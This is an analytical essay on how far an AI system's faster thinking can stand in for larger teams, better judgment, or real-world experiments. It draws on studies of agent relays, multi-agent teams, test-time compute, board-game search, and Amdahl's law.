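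Trammell says that researchers have barely studied this ceiling, and it is difficult to measure from the history of science. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* counted significant discoveries and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly as much as he thought the number of scientists had grown. On that evidence, λ would be close to zero. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who worked on graphene, said the simple experiments in his field were soon used up and each new one had to be far more complicated than the last. If discoveries were getting harder, output per scientist would have fallen even if scientists had divided their work perfectly. Trammell suggests testing this more cleanly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed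 period and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

An experiment by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, comes fairly close to this. In their system, an adviser agent reads the results so far and assigns experiments to parallel worker agents. Using 15 workers instead of one cut the elapsed time by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. But they held the amount of text the agents processed constant and let the quality of the results vary, and the best number of workers differed between tasks. On one task, larger teams were far behind a quarter of the way through but nearly level at the end. The tasks were also scored automatically, which makes it easier to combine many workers' attempts than it would be in diplomacy, for example.

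A value of λ also shows which way of spending a budget produces more. If one copy at speed *s* costs as much as *n* slow copies, the fast copy produces more whenever λ is below ln *s* / ln *n*. In Greenblatt and Lifland's company, with the larger estimate of the slow workforce, each 50-fold researcher replaces 150 slow ones, so the fast researchers produce more if λ is below 0.78. At OpenAI's normal price for its Ultrafast service, one copy writing 14 times faster costs as much as 84 standard copies, and the threshold is 0.60. On the sample of professional tasks that Ultrafast finished only 5.6 times sooner, the threshold falls to 0.49. With λ at 0.7, the fast researchers would produce more than the thirty million slow ones, but an OpenAI customer would usually do better to buy many slow copies.

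### Handing a train of thought to someone else

A group can work on a chain of dependent steps in shifts, each person continuing where the last one stopped. The research organization Ought tried an extreme version of this with human programmers in late 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the notes and unfinished code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or 13 to 60 hours for all 40.

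Some players spent their whole shift reading. In the longest relay, a one-line bug was still in the code when the 41st player finished, because ten minutes was not enough time to find it. Players made the most progress when someone had left them a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This is weak evidence about relays in general, because Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, the players were inexperienced, and 15 of the 40 relays had five or fewer players. But it does show how much of a short shift can go into catching up.

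AI agents have a stronger reason than people to work in relays, because a language model tends to make more mistakes as its record of earlier steps gets longer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this decline against the information lost whenever a fresh agent takes over from a summary. In their example, an agent checks a ledger of transactions one after another. They assume that it fails on about 1% of steps at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth, and that each handover cuts the chance of success by about 2%. On these assumptions, one agent would get through a hundred transactions without error about twice in 100,000 attempts, while twenty agents taking five transactions each would succeed about 16% of the time. With short ledgers the single agent does better, because its error rate hasn't risen enough to make a handover worthwhile.

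Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration, but they also measured one model's decline and handover losses on a ledger task. From these measurements, they calculated that a relay of five-step agents should start to win at about ten steps. The relay did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of their prediction each time. They did not run anything shorter than 20 steps, so they did not test the point at which the relay starts to win.

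Long sessions can also fail in the way Bostrom feared for a mind left to think for thousands of years. Zhang and colleagues ran CORAL, an existing system whose agents keep resuming their old conversations, on the problem of making code run faster on a graphics chip. The run lasted a billion tokens, but the last improvement came after 231 million. The agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they took no action. Zhang and colleagues' own system ends each conversation after a short stint. Software outside the agents stores the solutions and scores, and gives each new agent only the material it needs. On another code-optimization task, all three runs of this system beat all nine runs of its rivals on the same token budget.

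*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a much longer relay. The task was a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that takes more than a million moves. An agent that made a mistake on 1% of moves would be expected to fail after about a hundred. The system gave each agent a single move, had several agents vote on it, and completed the puzzle without an error. Each agent needed to know only the position of the discs, which a short message can convey in full, while the half-finished thoughts of Ought's programmers were much harder to write down.

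A single fast system can run these relays on its own by saving its notes, clearing its record and starting again, and it will finish sooner than slow agents passing the same notes to one another. Agents in the Towers of Hanoi system can split up the voting, but the million moves still have to happen in order. Relays do weaken one argument for a single continuous mind, since long experience with a problem can become a burden.

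### One agent against a team on the same budget

Several groups of researchers have compared one AI agent with a team allowed the same total amount of thinking. If the team has five members, the single agent can do five times as much thinking as each of them, and if it also ran five times faster, both sides would finish at the same time. These experiments therefore approximate a contest between one fast worker and several slow ones, except that the single agent runs at the same speed as the team members and so takes longer.

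There is a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to win. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that a summary cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material it summarizes:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *Y* is the answer, *C* is everything a single agent has in front of it, *M* is the messages team members send each other, and *I* is the amount of information one variable gives about another. An agent that used all of *C* perfectly could always do at least as well as a team relying on *M*. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens of thinking, a single agent averaged 39.0% correct across four models, compared with 38.0% for a pair of debating agents and 37.6% for a chain of agents. Teams did better only with 100 tokens,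 which was too few for either a single agent or a team to reason usefully. The differences at 500 tokens are small, so the experiment is better evidence that teams didn't help than that they did harm.

The largest comparison found both big gains and big losses from using teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and total computing budget for each. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8%, while the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. Records of the Minecraft runs show that the teams did worse because they used up their budget on messages. To craft an item, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished, while the team assigned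 one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. On software repairs, which are fairly serial work, teams did 2% to 15% worse.

The financial result is the best evidence here against Grace's claim that a fast mind can do anything a group can. The single agent had enough thinking time to do each team member's part in turn, but did not. It followed one line of search after another and covered too few sources. A fast mind might well learn to organize its time as a team would, but that does not guarantee that any particular system will. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems, so the advantage of using many agents may shrink as models improve.

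Other results are mixed. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct, did better with a team of agents when it used Google's Gemini 3, but better with a single agent when it used GPT-5 or either of two Anthropic models. *SquidAgent* (2026) traces many disappointing team results to dependencies that nobody listed when dividing the work, such as naming conventions and overall design choices. A single agent settles these as it works, while several agents settle them differently and then have to fix the mismatch.

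Communication also grows faster than the team, since eight agents can form 28 pairs and 32 agents can form 496. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build eight small web applications, and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. This is weak evidence about the best team size, because total token use kept rising as teams grew and the measure ignores software quality. The researchers' own more tightly organized team matched its rivals on quality but took longer to finish.

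Having many workers seems to help most when the work is physical. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested control methods on its own robot, and agents copied successful methods from one another. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a working method. The extra robots probably explain much of the gain, and one fast agent could have directed them all. With only one robot, though, a fast agent would have spent most of its time waiting for it.

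### Are corporations already superintelligences?

Some writers point to companies as evidence that superintelligence is nothing new. A large company can do things that no individual can, and it pursues goals, such as profit, that differ from those of society. Some of these writers conclude that we should worry more about companies, while others conclude that we should worry less about AI, because laws and markets have kept companies more or less under control.

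AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to general readers, accepts part of the comparison. A company can design every component of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because these tasks divide into pieces that a person can handle. But a company doesn't have superhuman speed or quality of thought. No number of employees can write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move, and ten thousand average physicists probably would not have discovered general relativity in Einstein's place. Garry Kasparov's 1999 win against a worldwide internet team suggests that numbers are a poor substitute for quality in strategy too.

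Engineers distinguish throughput, which is how much a system gets through in a given time, from latency, which is how long one item takes. A lorry full of hard drives has high throughput, but the first file takes hours to arrive. A company can have thousands of times a person's throughput, but it can't make a decision that needs human judgment faster than a person can, and it usually takes much longer.

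Grace observed that companies, governments and academic fields are notably slower than the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target, an employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as anyone could. The company contributes no new thinking in that moment, although it may have spent months or years working out the procedures that put the employee there.

A commenter on AISafety.info's article thought this underrates organization. He saw no reason why a sufficiently clever arrangement of human-level minds couldn't think more deeply, or even faster, than its members, and suggested that their interactions might imitate a single greater mind. The claim about depth is plausible, since a physicist's brain is made of billions of neurons that individually understand nothing, and companies may be far from the best possible arrangement of people. The claim about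 speed is true only for work that can be divided. A brain cannot react faster than its neurons can pass a signal, and a better-organized company would still have to wait for a person to make each judgment that the next one depended on.

This limit applies to companies made only of people. A company that gives some of its decisions to software can make them as fast as the software runs, and a company that uses a fast AI system gains speed the same way its rival did. The comparison with today's corporations therefore shows little about how a firm with its own fast machines would fare, though it does show that a firm cannot gain the same speed by hiring more people.

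## How far extra thinking time can replace better judgment

A firm that cannot match a machine's speed may still employ people with better judgment, and the machine would then have to compensate by thinking for longer. Vinge argued that longer thinking could not close a large gap, asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give a sped-up dog any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would pass in about nine hours, and it is hard to believe that the dog would understand prime numbers by the end.

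The opposite view is that better thinking amounts to faster thinking. It relies on the Turing machine argument that a person could in principle carry out any computation by hand.

### What the dog lacks

The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of this view in Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview. He argues that a brain can run any program, so hardware limits people only in speed and memory, and technology can extend both. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reprinted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that computers can supply any speed or memory we lack. He compares belief in a realm that only superhumans could explain to belief in the supernatural.

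Deutsch, like Vinge, would not expect much from speeding up a dog's mind. He guesses that an ape could have a human intellect, but only if someone transferred the program of a human mind into its brain through intricate changes to its neurons. Running the ape's own program faster would not give it one. He and Vinge disagree about whether any mind could be as far above us as we are above dogs.

Deutsch's argument also leaves open how a mind gets the right program. Patel asked him whether adults who cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, unless they had brain damage, they could learn the subject, but they might first have to learn much of the culture around it, including the habit of thinking logically. Bostrom's example of the person with an IQ of 85 suggests that a mind able to follow any set of rules may still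 be unable to find the right ones.

One participant in the online discussion said that, with an endless notebook and endless time, he could probably compute an enormous number, but this would have little to do with understanding the result. Another argued that limited memory restricts the theories a mind can entertain, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. Deutsch's answer to the second point is that people can add memory, as they always have with paper. That works well for storing facts, but it is less clear that it works for an idea that someone must hold in mind all at once.

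### Problems that outgrow any speed-up

Deutsch concedes that some problems would take too long. For example, he says people could not solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the gap between what a machine can compute at all and what it can compute in a reasonable time is often so vast that we should treat it as a difference in kind, and compares it to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

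Aaronson discusses a case from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956. A computer can always find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of a given length by checking every string of symbols of that length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2^*n* strings of length *n*. For *n* = 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation before the computer finished. Since each extra symbol doubles the work, a mind running a million times faster could search for proofs only about 20 symbols longer in the same time.

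Extra speed helps far more when the work grows slowly with the size of the problem. If the work grows in proportion to the size, a million-fold speed-up lets a mind handle a problem a million times larger in the same time. If the work grows with the square of the size, the problem can be only a thousand times larger.

The same reasoning applies to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats the rules as a table that lists a reply to every possible question. Such a table grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so nobody could search it fast enough to pass for a Chinese speaker.

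A better method can also help more than any fixed speed-up. A crude way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other, which takes about a trillion steps for a million items. A good method takes about 20 million. Someone who knew only the crude method would have to work 50,000 times faster to keep up, and the required speed-up grows with the list, reaching about 33 million times for a billion items.

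A fast mind of human ability could look for the better method itself, since people found it. Its success would depend partly on whether it could recognize a good answer. Many problems, such as jigsaws and Sudoku puzzles, have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Aaronson says that nearly all specialists assume this gap between checking and finding is real, though nobody has proved it. If it weren't, he writes, it would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

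### Tries, checks and blind spots

Natural selection shows how much a process without judgment can achieve when its results are tested. Over billions of years, it produced the human brain by keeping random variations that helped organisms survive. Vinge remarked that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run through possibilities in their heads. A fast mind could extend this advantage by trying many more possibilities, as long as it could tell which of them worked.

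A checkable task is one whose proposed answers can be tested quickly and reliably. If a mind has a 1% chance of solving such a task on each independent try, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries (1 − 0.99^100). If each try takes a person eight hours, a mind 10,000 times as fast (*s* = 10,000) can make a hundred in under five minutes.

Grace noted in *Superintelligence 5* that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by some factor. At least for checkable tasks, though, the chance of success per try gives speed and quality a common measure. A mind that succeeds on 1% of tries needs 69 tries to match the chance that a mind with a 50% success rate has on one try, so it must be 69 times faster to do this in the same period.

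Extra thinking time becomes a much worse substitute for better judgment as the task gets harder. The table shows how long a mind needs for a 63% chance of success if each try takes one hour of human thought.

| Chance of success per try | Human speed | 10,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 hours | 36 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 114 years | 4 days | 1 hour |
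| 1 in a billion | 114,000 years | 11 years | 6 weeks |
| 1 in a trillion | 114 million years | 11,400 years | 114 years |

If the mind can't check its answers, it must submit one of the hundred without knowing which is right, and its chance of success stays at 1%. It could pick the answer it reached most often, but that helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

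Unreliable checks are a more common problem than missing ones. Suppose a check always accepts a right answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. Since 99 in 100 answers are wrong, it accepts wrong answers about as often as right ones, and the first answer to pass is right only about half the time. More tries do not improve those odds. If the check accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, the first to pass would be right 91% of the time. AI developers often train a second model to judge the first model's answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that such judges are only proxies, unlike checks run by a program.

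The calculation also assumes independent tries. A mind with a systematic blind spot makes the same mistake every time, so it never succeeds, however often it tries. An intermediate case is a mind with a 2% chance per try on half of its problems and no chance on the other half. On the first try, it does as well on average as a mind with a 1% chance on every problem. After a hundred tries at each problem, it has solved about 43% of them, compared with 63% for the other mind, and it can never solve more than half.

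Current AI systems are closer to this mixed case than to independent tries. METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, runs each model several times on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Repeating a failed task therefore helps less than the simple formula implies.

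*Interaction Scaling* (2026) found that extra computing helped a model more when it could revise its work after outside feedback. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, on 15 hard programming tasks. In one method, the model wrote many separate answers, and a task counted as solved if any of them passed. This solved 80% of the tasks with a budget of 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, a difference within the noise. Methods that used feedback started lower, at around 60%, but reached 91% to 93% with 5,000 tokens and at least 97.8% with 20,000. Thinking without feedback levelled off well below 100%.

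The likely reason is that a fresh attempt repeats the old mistake, while feedback on a failed attempt shows the model where to look. With 15 tasks, each one is worth almost seven percentage points, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the gap is large, which suggests that a fast mind gains much more from a check that explains a failure than from one that only reports it.

### Long chains of steps

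Much useful work takes many steps that must all go right. If a project has a hundred steps and a mind gets each one right 99% of the time, the project succeeds 37% of the time. A faster mind with the same accuracy finishes sooner but still succeeds 37% of the time. If it can also check each step and retry it once after an error, the chance of failing at a step falls to one in 10,000, and the project succeeds 99% of the time, with about one retry on average.

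Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it must keep to tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it must keep to tasks about a seventieth as long.

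METR's measurements were somewhat worse than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, completed half of the tasks that took people 59 minutes, but it could complete 80% only when tasks took about 15 minutes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR reports that the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the length for 50% success.

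Because Ord measures an agent's half-life in human working time, running the agent faster does not lengthen it. At *s* = 10,000, an agent with a half-life of one hour has an even chance of failing within about a third of a second. It can start again, but the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the length of the project. A ten-hour project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If the agent can check the result only at the end, it needs about 10,000 hours of work, or one hour of calendar time. For a forty-hour project, the same method takes about 500,000 years. If the agent could check its work after every hour and redo whatever had failed, the forty-hour project would take about 80 hours of work, or 29 seconds.

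Ord also compared agents with people. About half of METR's human participants succeeded at 90-minute tasks. If they had failed at a constant rate, only about 6% would have succeeded at twelve-hour tasks, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but noted that this result could also come from mixing people of different ability, because the weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones make up most of the later successes.

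The same problem arises when tasks differ in difficulty. According to Zhao, Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao objects that a curve of success against task length cannot show this. If every task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder than others, the combined curve would look as if the rate were falling. Zhao proves that the usual curve can also arise when the failure rate rises within each task.

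Zhao proposes using repeated runs to tell these cases apart. If the agent's runs on a given task usually end the same way, differences between tasks explain much of the curve. Zhao also cites an analysis of how much shorter a task must be for four runs in a row, rather than a single run, to succeed half the time. Under Ord's original model, with equally hard tasks, it must be four times shorter. The measured figure was about 2.3 or 2.4, so the runs agreed with each other more than that model predicts. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's own results count against a failure rate that stays level or falls, though this depends on assumptions that the data cannot test. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao leaves open whether agents really become more likely to fail as they go on or whether human working time is a poor measure of difficulty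 for a machine.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) provides a more direct test, with 10,664 runs of the same kinds of task at many lengths. Wherever a task was at all difficult for a model, success fell as the number of steps grew. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fit the results best. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then dropped sharply. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. A mind may therefore work reliably for a long time but fail once a project passes a certain length, which would make its failures hard to predict from its record on shorter projects.

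### Training against thinking time in board games

The value of thinking time can be measured more cleanly in board games, because the rules settle who won. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which two players place tokens to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. The programs used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. During a game, the network suggests moves and a search explores where they lead. Training improves the network's suggestions, which are the closest thing the program has to judgment. The amount of search is its thinking time.

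Jones varied how many positions a program searched, from one to 512, on a nine-by-nine board. Longer searches made it much stronger, but the gains eventually flattened. A program with a tenth of its rival's training could play equally well by searching about 15 times as much, and one with a hundredth would need to search about 225 times as much. Within this range, thinking time replaced judgment at a steady and practical rate.

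The rate surprised Jones, who had expected compute to achieve much less when used for search than for training. He thinks search can replace training at this rate because it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position the program might meet. This is encouraging for a fast mind with only a few important decisions to make.

Jones also found that a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. A simple model gives the same result. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time, one with ten times as many wins 91%, and one with a hundred times as many wins 99%. Each draw is like an attempt at a task whose results can be checked perfectly, because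 comparing two numbers always shows which is higher. Jones regards the match with Hex as a coincidence until someone tests it in other games.

Extra thinking time stops helping once a program plays perfectly, and on the nine-by-nine board the best programs were already on a par with perfect play. Larger boards leave more room to improve, but each increase in board size multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven. At that rate, 10,000 times as much computation extends perfect play by about five board sizes, and a million times as much by about seven.

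Hex is also unusually favorable to a fast mind. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games without waiting for anyone. In most conflicts between firms or governments, each side hides part of its position and nobody can replay the contest.

### Language models that think for longer

Developers can make a language model think for longer by letting it write more before it answers, and the gains can be large. *Think Fast* (2026) tested leading models without any written reasoning, and they succeeded half the time on problems that take people a little over three minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had already done as well on 59-minute tasks when METR allowed it to reason and use tools. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ.

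*Think Fast* also compared how long problems took people with how many tokens of reasoning they needed from o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. On the fitted relationship, a problem that takes a person ten times as long needs about 15 times as many tokens. If this held for harder problems, the speed-up over people of a model that writes at a constant speed would fall by about a third with every tenfold increase in human time. A machine 100 times faster than a person at ten-minute problems would be about 44 times faster at problems that take a person roughly seventeen hours.

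Many models reach a point where more reasoning stops helping. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 500 tokens, they solved 28% and 25% of the problems, respectively. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. The models were fairly small, and with 60 problems a small dip may be due to chance.

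*Concise-9B* (2026) found that gains lasted longer in two other small models, which kept improving on hard problems up to 32,000 tokens and beyond. On most tests, though, the longest pieces of reasoning were the least often correct, partly because hard problems need more reasoning and models get them wrong more often. *Concise-9B* concludes that a larger budget helps because it lets a model finish, and that much of a long train of thought contributes nothing to the answer. A version trained to reason in fewer words solved more of the hard problems than the original model within 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, but its lead was gone by 32,000, and the original did better with no limit. The training mostly had the same effect as making the model faster.

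Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, separated the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty by sampling five answers to each question and comparing the longer ones with the shorter ones. In other tests, they told the models how much to reason. A typical easy question described an apple and an orange, added a few irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all questions like this right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distracting statements and it chose how long to reason.

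In their written reasoning, the models noticed the distraction, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distraction, apparently because they were trying to use all the information in front of them. OpenAI's o3 resisted distractions better, but it did badly when the question resembled a famous paradox, as if the resemblance meant that the problem must be hard. When models had to predict students' grades, some shifted their attention, with more reasoning, from a sensible factor to one that had little to do with grades. Showing them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

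These errors are failures of judgment about what matters, and longer thinking made them worse. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where this would happen, so their results don't show how common it is. On ordinary arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did no harm. The study tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be less prone to these errors.

For models that interpret pictures, the value of extra thinking also depends on the task. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that limiting such models to 300 tokens made them do worse on problems that needed reasoning. On a test of questions about real-world photographs, however, a larger budget brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the score. A model that has misread a picture can reason at length without correcting the mistake.

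Newer models have better quick judgment and hold up better over long tasks. According to *Think Fast*, the length of problem that leading models can solve without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the strongest models were still almost perfect on some tasks at lengths where weaker models had already declined. A fast copy of an old model competing with newer ones therefore has to use some of its speed to make up for their better quick judgment.

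### Which strategic work can be checked

METR's tasks may make speed look more useful than it would be in a contest. Ord points out that a program could score all of them, that none involved dealing with other agents, and that resource limits were loose. When METR's researchers read failed runs by older models, they found that agents still struggled in messier situations, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to look for information. Strategy against a rival usually involves both problems.

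Some of a strategist's work is easy to check. An attack on a copy of a rival's software either gets in or fails. A program can check a formal proof, a delivery schedule that might send two lorries to the same loading bay at once, or a chip layout that might break the manufacturer's rules. The results of a search for earlier patents that might invalidate a competitor's are nearly as easy to check, since a lawyer can read a promising document in an hour. A fast mind with ordinary talent should do very well at all of these tasks, because it can try and discard thousands of bad ideas for each good one.

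In other work, people find out only later whether customers will like a product, for example, or whether a drug will work in patients. Thinking can narrow the choice of what to try, but the answer comes only after the trial.

Reading a rival's intentions is harder still. Suppose a company has to decide whether a competitor's price cut is the start of a price war or a way to clear old stock. A fast mind can write out ten thousand scenarios, but all of them rest on its own assumptions about how the competitor thinks. A summary holds no more information than its source, a rule Tran and Kiela applied to teams of AI agents. Likewise, thinking longer about the same evidence can bring out what it implies but can't add new evidence.

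Repeated thinking reduces careless errors. Suppose that half of the average squared error in the mind's estimate of the competitor's plans comes from random slips, and half from a lasting misconception about how such companies behave. If the mind averages many estimates, the slips cancel out but the misconception remains, so its typical error falls by at most about 29%. A slower analyst who is just as careless, but whose misconception is half as large, would do better than that after averaging only two estimates.

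The fast mind could try to make the question checkable by testing its theories on past cases. This works when there are plenty of cases, as there might be for price cuts in supermarkets. With few cases, speed becomes a hazard. If the company knows how 20 similar price cuts turned out, a rule that guesses at random has about one chance in a million of getting all 20 right. A person who tests ten rules can be fairly confident in one that fits every case. A mind that tests a million should expect to find one that fits by luck, and it couldn't tell that rule from a true one until the competitor made its next move.

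## Work that has to wait for the world

A faster mind still has to wait as long as anyone else to see a competitor's next move. Most projects involve some waiting of this kind, such as waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set. The waiting share, written *w*, is the fraction of a task's original duration that faster thinking cannot shorten.

### How waiting limits speed

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before, however many processors there are. The same reasoning applies to fast thinking. Suppose a task takes a person one unit of time, of which *w* is waiting and 1 − *w* is thinking. A mind that thinks *s* times faster still waits for *w*, but gets through the thinking in (1 − *w*)/*s*. Its overall speed-up is the old duration divided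 by the new one:

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

If 10% of a task is waiting, a machine that thinks 50 times faster needs 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 of the original time, so it finishes 8.5 times as fast. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes 9.9 times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed 1/*w*, where *w* is the fraction of the original time spent waiting, so the limit here is ten.

| Waiting share | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10,000 times faster | Limit |
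|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 34 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

When a project involves a lot of waiting, a moderately fast machine can nearly keep pace with a very fast one. Suppose one machine is 50 times faster than a person, another is 1,000 times faster, and each takes on a project that takes a person a year. If 10% of the year is waiting, the slower machine finishes in 43 days and the faster one in 37. If only 0.1% is waiting, the slower machine takes about eight days and the faster one about 18 hours. The faster machine finishes six or seven days earlier in both cases, which is enough if the prize is a patent. But if the machines do many such projects one after another, the faster one completes 9.9 a year and the slower one 8.5 in the first case, compared with 500 and 48 in the second.

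The formula assumes that nobody thinks while waiting. If a biologist writes up last month's results during a ten-day cell culture, writing faster does not shorten the culture. Finding *w* therefore means counting only the steps that determine the finishing date.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking hard enough about them. He expects slower processes to hold back progress however fast anyone thinks. The post quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines.

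Kelly replied that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. The data do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expected AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, but not to produce instant discoveries.

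Even in the scenario that Kelly attacks, the AI spends most of its time waiting for a delivery. The disagreement is about how many deliveries it needs. If the first set of proteins works, the plan takes less than three days. If the AI needs a hundred rounds, each depending on the results of the last, the deliveries alone take about seven months, and faster thinking would save only a few hours per round.

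Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is far more optimistic than Kelly about what AI can do, but his list of obstacles is similar. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), starts from the economists' point that more of one input stops helping when another runs short, as when an air force has more pilots than planes. He then lists what might hold back a very intelligent system:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people take the time they take, and many experiments have to follow one another.
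- Data may be lacking, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do.
- Physics rules some things out, such as travelling faster than light.

Faster thinking does little about most of these. In a chaotic system, for example, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only ten days, and that accuracy has to come from better instruments.

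Amodei's imagined AI thinks 10 to 100 times faster than a person, but it is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He guesses that it would make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical about fitting 100 years into one, because experiments take a minimum time and scientists must repeat some of them in sequence. By Amdahl's formula, thinking 100 times faster speeds up the work only tenfold if about 9% of the original time was spent waiting.

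A mind that was only faster would probably do worse than the AI Amodei describes, because part of his case rests on talent. He observes that a tiny number of researchers make most of the big discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Perhaps they lacked time to look, in which case a faster mind would have helped, or perhaps few people had the insight to notice.

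Better judgment can also shorten the wait. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. COVID vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months, and Amodei says two would arguably have been enough. A machine that thought faster but found only mediocre drugs would still face long trials.

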